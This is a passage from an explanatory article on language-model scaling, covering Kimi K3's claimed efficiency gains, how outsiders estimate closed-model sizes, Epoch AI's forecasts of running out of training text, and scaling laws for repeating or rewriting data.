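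In K2's training run, the highest scores quickly rose to the cap of 100 and stayed there until about 30 percent of the way through, then fell to a normal range without any change to the settings. In smaller experiments, Moonshot found that clipping did not harm the loss. It did not train a second K2 without clipping, which would have been extremely expensive. The evidence for clipping's benefit therefore comes from a medium-sized model whose scores exploded without it and from K2, which trained smoothly with it.

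Clipping adds almost no computation, because the ordinary calculation already produces the highest scores. Other remedies can slow training more. SK Telecom kept A.X K2 stable with an extra operation that reduced training speed by 5 percent. DeepSeek adopted Muon for its V4 models and credited it with faster and more stable training. Moonshot trained K3 with a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately.

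### Does Kimi K3 get 2.5 times as much from its compute?

Moonshot states that K3 improves "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times compared with K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains this as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute in Moonshot's training runs. K3's recipe should therefore reach the same loss as K2's with about 40 percent of the compute.

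Moonshot made the measurement itself, and *Kimi K3* bases it on scaling curves for the two models. The figure therefore compares two ways of building and training a model. It does not mean that K3 is 2.5 times as good as K2, or that it took less compute to train. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken over three times as much compute.

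Moonshot attributes the gain to the new attention layers, a new way of connecting layers, the changes to the experts and "refined training and data recipes". Published results account for part of it:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Attention Residuals | 1.25-fold |
| Raising sparsity from 48 to 56 | About 1.05-fold |
| Everything else, to reach 2.5-fold | About 1.9-fold |

Attention Residuals let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers, whereas an ordinary transformer adds all the outputs together. The figure of 1.25 comes from Chen and colleagues. The second row extends the power law fitted to K2's sparsity experiments above. The last row assumes the savings multiply, which may not be exactly true.

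Of the changes to the experts, Moonshot's announcement emphasises higher sparsity most, but this is unlikely to have contributed much by itself. By one measure K3 is even less sparse than K2, because it uses 3.7 percent of its parameters on each token instead of 3.1 percent. This is because more of its computation happens outside the experts. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, with 33 million parameters each. Together they hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or 98 percent of the total. But each token uses only 16 experts per layer, which account for 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. More than half of the computation on each token therefore happens outside the experts, compared with about a third in K2.

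Better text probably explains some of the remaining saving. To measure how much, a developer would have to train both designs on the same data at several compute budgets and compare their losses on text that isn't too similar to either training set. Downloading K3 doesn't help, because its parameters don't include the training text or the smaller models used to produce the curves.

Test scores can't settle the matter either. At its release, K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models in Moonshot's comparison. *On Kimi K3*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that a preliminary score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. Mowshowitz doubts that K3 performs much differently in practice from what one would expect of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

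That is compatible with Moonshot's figure. The trend line already includes Chinese developers' yearly efficiency gains, so a model can fall exactly on it and still be much more efficient than its predecessor. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 2.5 times the compute would also lower the loss by only about 0.01 at a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### How large are the closed models of 2026?

xAI has been unusually open about size for a developer of leading closed models. It has said its models have 1.5 trillion and 2 trillion parameters, which would place them between K2 and K3. Outside estimates and rumours put the largest models from other companies at 8 to 10 trillion parameters, but the developers have not confirmed these figures.

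Outsiders estimating a model's size usually start with its speed. To generate each token, the chips have to read all the model's active parameters from memory. If a server can read 20 terabytes per second and generates 100 tokens per second for a single user, it can read at most 200 gigabytes per token. That is enough for 200 billion active parameters at one byte each.

The answer depends heavily on details outsiders can't see. If the developer stores parameters in half a byte, as Moonshot does for K3's experts, the limit doubles to 400 billion. Many services also use a small draft model to guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks all at once. If two guesses succeed on average, each check yields three tokens, because the large model also produces one of its own. The large model then reads its parameters only a third as often, so the limit triples.

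Prices offer a second clue to a closed model's size, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. An outsider can compare the closed model's price with that of an open model of known size, such as K3, which has 104 billion active parameters and costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. But prices include an unknown profit margin. Chen and colleagues found that two weeks after K3's announcement, no company offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter charged less than Moonshot did, which suggests that the price did not yet closely reflect the cost of running the model.

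Both methods estimate active parameters, so estimating the total also requires assuming a ratio of total to active parameters. That ratio is 21 in A.X K2, 27 in K3 and 33 in V4-Pro. Someone who knew only that K3 used 104 billion parameters per token could therefore have estimated its total at anywhere from 2.2 to 3.4 trillion.

A test of obscure facts might narrow the range, because the two V4 models suggest that knowledge depends more on total parameters than reasoning does. But scores would also depend on the choice of training text, and any model that can search the web would have to take the test with search turned off.

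With the same ratios, a model with 8 to 10 trillion parameters would use between 240 and 480 billion on each token, a range that includes the 405 billion of Meta's largest dense model from 2024. Stored at 4 bits each, its parameters would take 4 to 5 terabytes, about three times as much as K3's. The 64-chip systems that Moonshot recommends for K3 could hold that, so the rumoured sizes are technically possible.

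## The supply of text and the limits of repeating it

The largest training sets that developers have described in detail contain 33 to 36 trillion tokens. A dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 200 trillion under the Chinchilla rule, and people may not have written that much usable text. Epoch AI forecast in 2022 that developers would run out of high-quality text around 2024, and forecast in 2024 that they would run out of all usable public text around 2028. Developers can postpone the shortage by training on the same text several times or by having models write more.

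### How Epoch AI made its forecasts

The method is to estimate how much usable text exists, project how fast training sets will grow, and find the year in which they would be as large as the supply. The first version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), added up the supply from individual sources. For example, it took an estimate of 114 million English scientific articles on the web in 2014, added 50% for later growth, and multiplied by 6,000 words per article to get about a trillion words. Digitised books added 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words and public computer code 0.3 to 4.2 trillion.

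These three sources made up 30 to 50 percent of the high-quality datasets of the time, and selected web pages made up most of the rest. The team scaled up its total for the three sources accordingly and estimated 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a 90 percent interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Its estimate for text of any quality was far larger and less certain, from about 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words.

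The team made one projection of demand by extending the past growth of datasets, which had been doubling every 16 months, and another by projecting training compute and calculating the compute-optimal number of tokens. Both gave a median date in 2024 for using up the high-quality text, with 90 percent intervals ending in 2025. The widely reported claim that good text would run out by 2026 came from these projections. Text of any quality would last until 2032 by one projection and 2040 by the other.

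The second version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the usable supply at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers training compute-optimal models would use all of it in 2028 (80 percent interval 2026 to 2032), in a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The supply estimate rose about thirtyfold in two years for two main reasons. The first estimate assumed that good datasets need a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books. Later research found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages could do better than those trained on curated text, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Other research found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

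A thirtyfold change in supply moved the date by only four years because demand grows exponentially. If compute grows fivefold a year, compute-optimal datasets grow by a factor of 2.2 a year (the square root of 5), or thirtyfold in a little over four years. The 2024 interval for supply spans a factor of ten, which corresponds to about three years of growth at the same rate. A very rough estimate of supply can therefore still give a useful date, provided that the projection of demand is right.

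### How the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The 2022 forecast was right about demand but underestimated supply. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token. Training sets thus passed 9 trillion words almost exactly when the forecast said they would, though the comparison is rough because Meta's count includes code and some repeated text. Datasets then kept growing, and a year later Alibaba used more than twice as many tokens for Qwen3 as Meta had for Llama 3. The forecast's mistake was to treat the composition of datasets in 2022 as a limit on what developers could use.

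In April 2024, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that its researchers had already become "a bit more optimistic" because broader kinds of data might be enough to keep scaling going. Two months later, in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data*, his colleague Tamay Besiroglu still saw "a serious bottleneck".

The 2024 forecast's range of 2026 to 2032 has only just begun, and the AI Index Report 2026 still cites it, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. Training compute is on schedule for the forecast's median date of 2028. If the largest run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

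Published token counts have grown much more slowly than the historical rate of 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, they would have risen from Llama 3's 15 trillion to more than 200 trillion by April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion. The leading closed models may have used more. Some compute now goes to reinforcement learning, which uses little pretraining text, so demand for text may grow more slowly than compute.

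The forecast also depends on how heavily developers overtrain. For a fixed amount of compute, the number of tokens rises with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so training at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio takes ten times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a developer maximising profit might go that far, and the supply would then have run out in 2025. At five times the Chinchilla ratio, the supply would last until 2027. The largest published runs, measured by compute, have stayed well below 100 times the ratio.

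Progress would not stop as soon as new text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging their models while training on the same 300 trillion tokens. In a simple calculation with the Chinchilla formula, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could bring gains equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. They also expected developers to find other ways to continue, since a shortage would give them a reason to spend more on the problem.

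### What repetition buys

Epoch AI raised its estimate because of a finding by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens four times over, and another of the same size on 178 billion tokens once. The first model's final loss was only 0.5 percent higher.

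To predict the effect of further passes, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective tokens:

D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/k))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and k is a constant the team fitted at about 15. The first pass counts in full, and each later pass is worth roughly 6 percent less than the one before.

| Epochs | Effective tokens per unique token | Average value of a repeated token, relative to a new one |
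|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.63 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 16 | Approaches 0 |

No matter how often a developer repeats a dataset, it can never be worth more than new text 16 times its size. Most of that gain comes in the first 16 epochs.

Muennighoff and colleagues treated parameters the same way, with each parameter beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text counting for less than the one before. In their fit, extra parameters lost value sooner than extra epochs, so they advised developers with limited text to put most additional compute into more epochs and less into larger models.

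In their formula, effective tokens never decrease, so the predicted loss never rises, but the measured loss did rise in their experiments when a model was too large or trained for too long. They left this effect out of the formula because they expected that better settings could prevent it. For runs that got worse partway through, such as those with 44 epochs, the formula predicted far too low a loss.

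### The advice reversed

In 2026 Lovelace and colleagues traced the preference for more epochs to the baseline used by Muennighoff and colleagues, who had taken the constants for new text from DeepMind's experiments instead of fitting them to their own. Those constants explained only 71 percent of the variation in loss among the single-epoch runs, which repeated no text. The Chinchilla formula explained 99 percent when refitted to the same runs.

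The poor baseline had affected the rest of the fit. With the original constants, extra parameters lost value quickly, with a decay scale of about 5, compared with 15 for repeated tokens. Refitting the constants raised the scale for parameters to about 3,300, so extra parameters lost almost no value and the same formula favoured larger models trained for fewer epochs.

One experiment counts against the reversal. Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 300 times the compute of the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues. Their model had 27 percent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law gives, and it reached a lower loss than a model that followed the law. Refitting a formula doesn't change that result, but it is a single comparison between two fairly similar sizes.

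Lovelace and colleagues then proposed a law that counts every repeated token as new and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

The last term is zero for a single epoch. It grows with each further epoch, and it grows faster for a large model with little text. A fuller version, with exponents fitted to 153 runs of up to a billion parameters, follows the data more closely. In that version the penalty rises as the number of extra epochs to the power 1.7 and the number of parameters to the power 1.3. These are its predictions for 500 million unique tokens:

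| Epochs | 250 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 3.32 | 3.22 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 2.93 | 2.89 |
| 8 | 2.95 | 2.92 | 3.06 |
| 16 | 3.01 | 3.22 | 3.99 |

The billion-parameter model does best with about four epochs and then gets worse quickly. Training the smallest model for sixteen epochs, the middle one for eight or the largest for four takes the same compute, and the largest has the lowest loss. The penalty rises more steeply with extra epochs than with extra parameters.

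The team tested this by training the model that each law gives for the same text and budget. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the trained model reached a loss of 3.02. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, for a loss of 2.96. The new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, for a loss of 2.88.

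Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also add an overfitting term, but theirs depends only on the model's size and the amount of unique text. The difference is partly due to measurement, since they record the lowest loss at any point in a run, which extra epochs can't raise, while Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end. Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 extrapolation tests. It also includes the price of data. When text is free, the best plan is close to the Chinchilla law's. As text gets more expensive, it becomes better to buy less and repeat it more.

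### How many epochs are worthwhile?

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and also trained models of each size on various amounts of new text. They could then look up how much new text would have given the same loss as a repeated run.

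A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. After that, the value depended on how long the model trained for its size. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones, on average, after about:

2.7 × (D / N)^0.24 epochs

That comes to around 5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 epochs at 300. Under the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the same point comes later, after about 25 epochs.

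These less favourable measurements are still consistent with Epoch AI's allowance for repetition. When Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on a billion unique tokens for four epochs, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a new one for the smallest model and 0.59 for one with a billion parameters. Four epochs were therefore equivalent to one epoch on 2.8 to 3.4 times as much unique text, which is within the two- to fivefold increase that Epoch AI used.

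Chai and Xiong can also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether repetition hurts large models more than small ones. With a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed. Developers therefore have to repeat text less as models grow only if they can't enlarge the dataset to match.

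The order of the text matters too. Going through one part of the dataset several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats across the whole run. When only one kind of text is scarce, developers can mix it with other text. Apple's *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found, across more than 2,000 training runs, that they could reuse a small specialised collection 15 to 20 times if they mixed it with plenty of general text. This is closer to normal practice, since developers seldom repeat all their data equally.

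### Does a fixed dataset limit the size of a model?

For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fit predicts the lowest loss from a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, using more compute to enlarge the model or train for more epochs raises the loss. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) found a similar limit. In larger models, test performance stopped improving or declined even as training loss kept falling. The paper suggests doing more computation on each token without a proportional increase in parameters.

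Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. In their scaling law, the best number of parameters and the best number of epochs for a fixed dataset both keep growing with compute. The two results are compatible because Chai and Xiong used the same training methods for all their models, while Vegesna and colleagues changed theirs as models grew.

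The most important change is to weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise its text. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. The higher setting made models worse after one epoch but better when text was scarce and compute plentiful. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best plan with ordinary weight decay gave a loss of 2.90, slightly worse than their result with two thirds of the compute, while strong weight decay gave 2.81. Vegesna and colleagues go further, increasing weight decay steeply with both model size and the number of epochs.

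The other change is ensembling, which means training several models and averaging their predictions. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, explain why it helps with a simplified mathematical model, in which the error of an ensemble of M models is:

shared error + (individual error / M)

The shared error comes partly from the dataset the models share. The individual error comes from random differences between the models, and in the case the team analysed, this is the part that keeps growing late in training. Averaging shrinks it, so each model can often train for longer. In experiments on 100 million tokens, four models together had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model of twice the width, using the same compute. Single models reached their lowest loss after roughly 9 to 14 epochs.

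*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) had already combined the two methods on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, large models and many epochs raised the loss. When weight decay was tuned for each model size, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, and ensembling lowered it further. Both curves approach a limit above zero, so a fixed dataset allows only limited improvement, however much compute is used.

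### An extrapolation to 7,000 times Chinchilla's size

The Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters for 5 trillion unique tokens. For the same tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times the compute used to train Grok 4, Vegesna and colleagues' law gives roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many.

The total of 1.75 quadrillion parameters covers an entire ensemble and probably includes some networks more than once. If all those parameters were separate, training them on 5 trillion tokens would take 5.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per epoch by the 6ND rule. The budget would then allow fewer than two epochs, but Vegesna and colleagues describe several. They probably save copies of each network at different points in a single run and average the predictions of all the copies. The copies need no extra training, but each adds its full parameter count to the total.

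The extrapolation is also extremely long. Their example of fitting weight decay uses three model sizes and 50 million tokens, and 5 trillion tokens is 100,000 times as much text. They checked their rules for the training settings at 16 times the compute used to fit them, and the loss was within 0.01 of the best they could find. This is a good result for practical use at small scale, but 10²⁹ FLOP is more than 3 billion times the largest budget at which Lovelace and colleagues tested a similar law.

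An error of 0.1 in the exponent on unique tokens would change that part of the formula by a factor of about three over a 100,000-fold range. Lovelace and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.05 to 0.16 for the exponents in their penalty. Several independent experiments support the direction of the result, towards larger models with stronger weight decay, but there is almost no such support for the figure of 7,000.

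Vegesna and colleagues also argue from biology. They estimate that a person has about 100 trillion synapses and learns from about 200 million tokens of language, or 500,000 synapses per token. A Chinchilla-style model, by contrast, has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, and people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, which the token count leaves out.

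### Synthetic and rewritten text

Models can also write training text. In 2022 Epoch AI noted that this could make the supply practically unlimited, but it was unsure how useful the text would be. Two years later, Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming. Those fields have an advantage because a developer can run a program or check an answer and discard the failures.

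Developers now use model-generated text on a large scale. Alibaba reported that its earlier models had generated trillions of the tokens used to train Qwen3, including textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Qwen3's token total therefore overstates how much human text Alibaba needed, which is another reason to be careful when comparing token counts with Epoch AI's estimate of supply.

When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, it rewrote some of its best text so that the model could learn more from it. In a test on factual questions, a model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 percent correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9 percent. The amount of training was similar, so the varied wording seems to have helped the model learn the facts. But rewriting can't supply facts that the original lacks, and a careless rewrite can introduce errors.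 For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice.

Rewording repeated text probably helps more than changing it superficially. Chai and Xiong kept the wording but split the text into different tokens on each pass, and found that this helped only under heavy repetition.

The evidence that generated text harms models comes mainly from training on unchecked output. Semafor describes an experiment in which a language model that Meta released in 2022 got worse when it trained on generated text, because false statements in one round carry over into the next. This is a danger for developers who collect web pages, since they may not know which ones other people's models wrote. It is a weaker objection to rewriting a known source or generating programs that a computer can test, because the developer can check the text against something outside the model.
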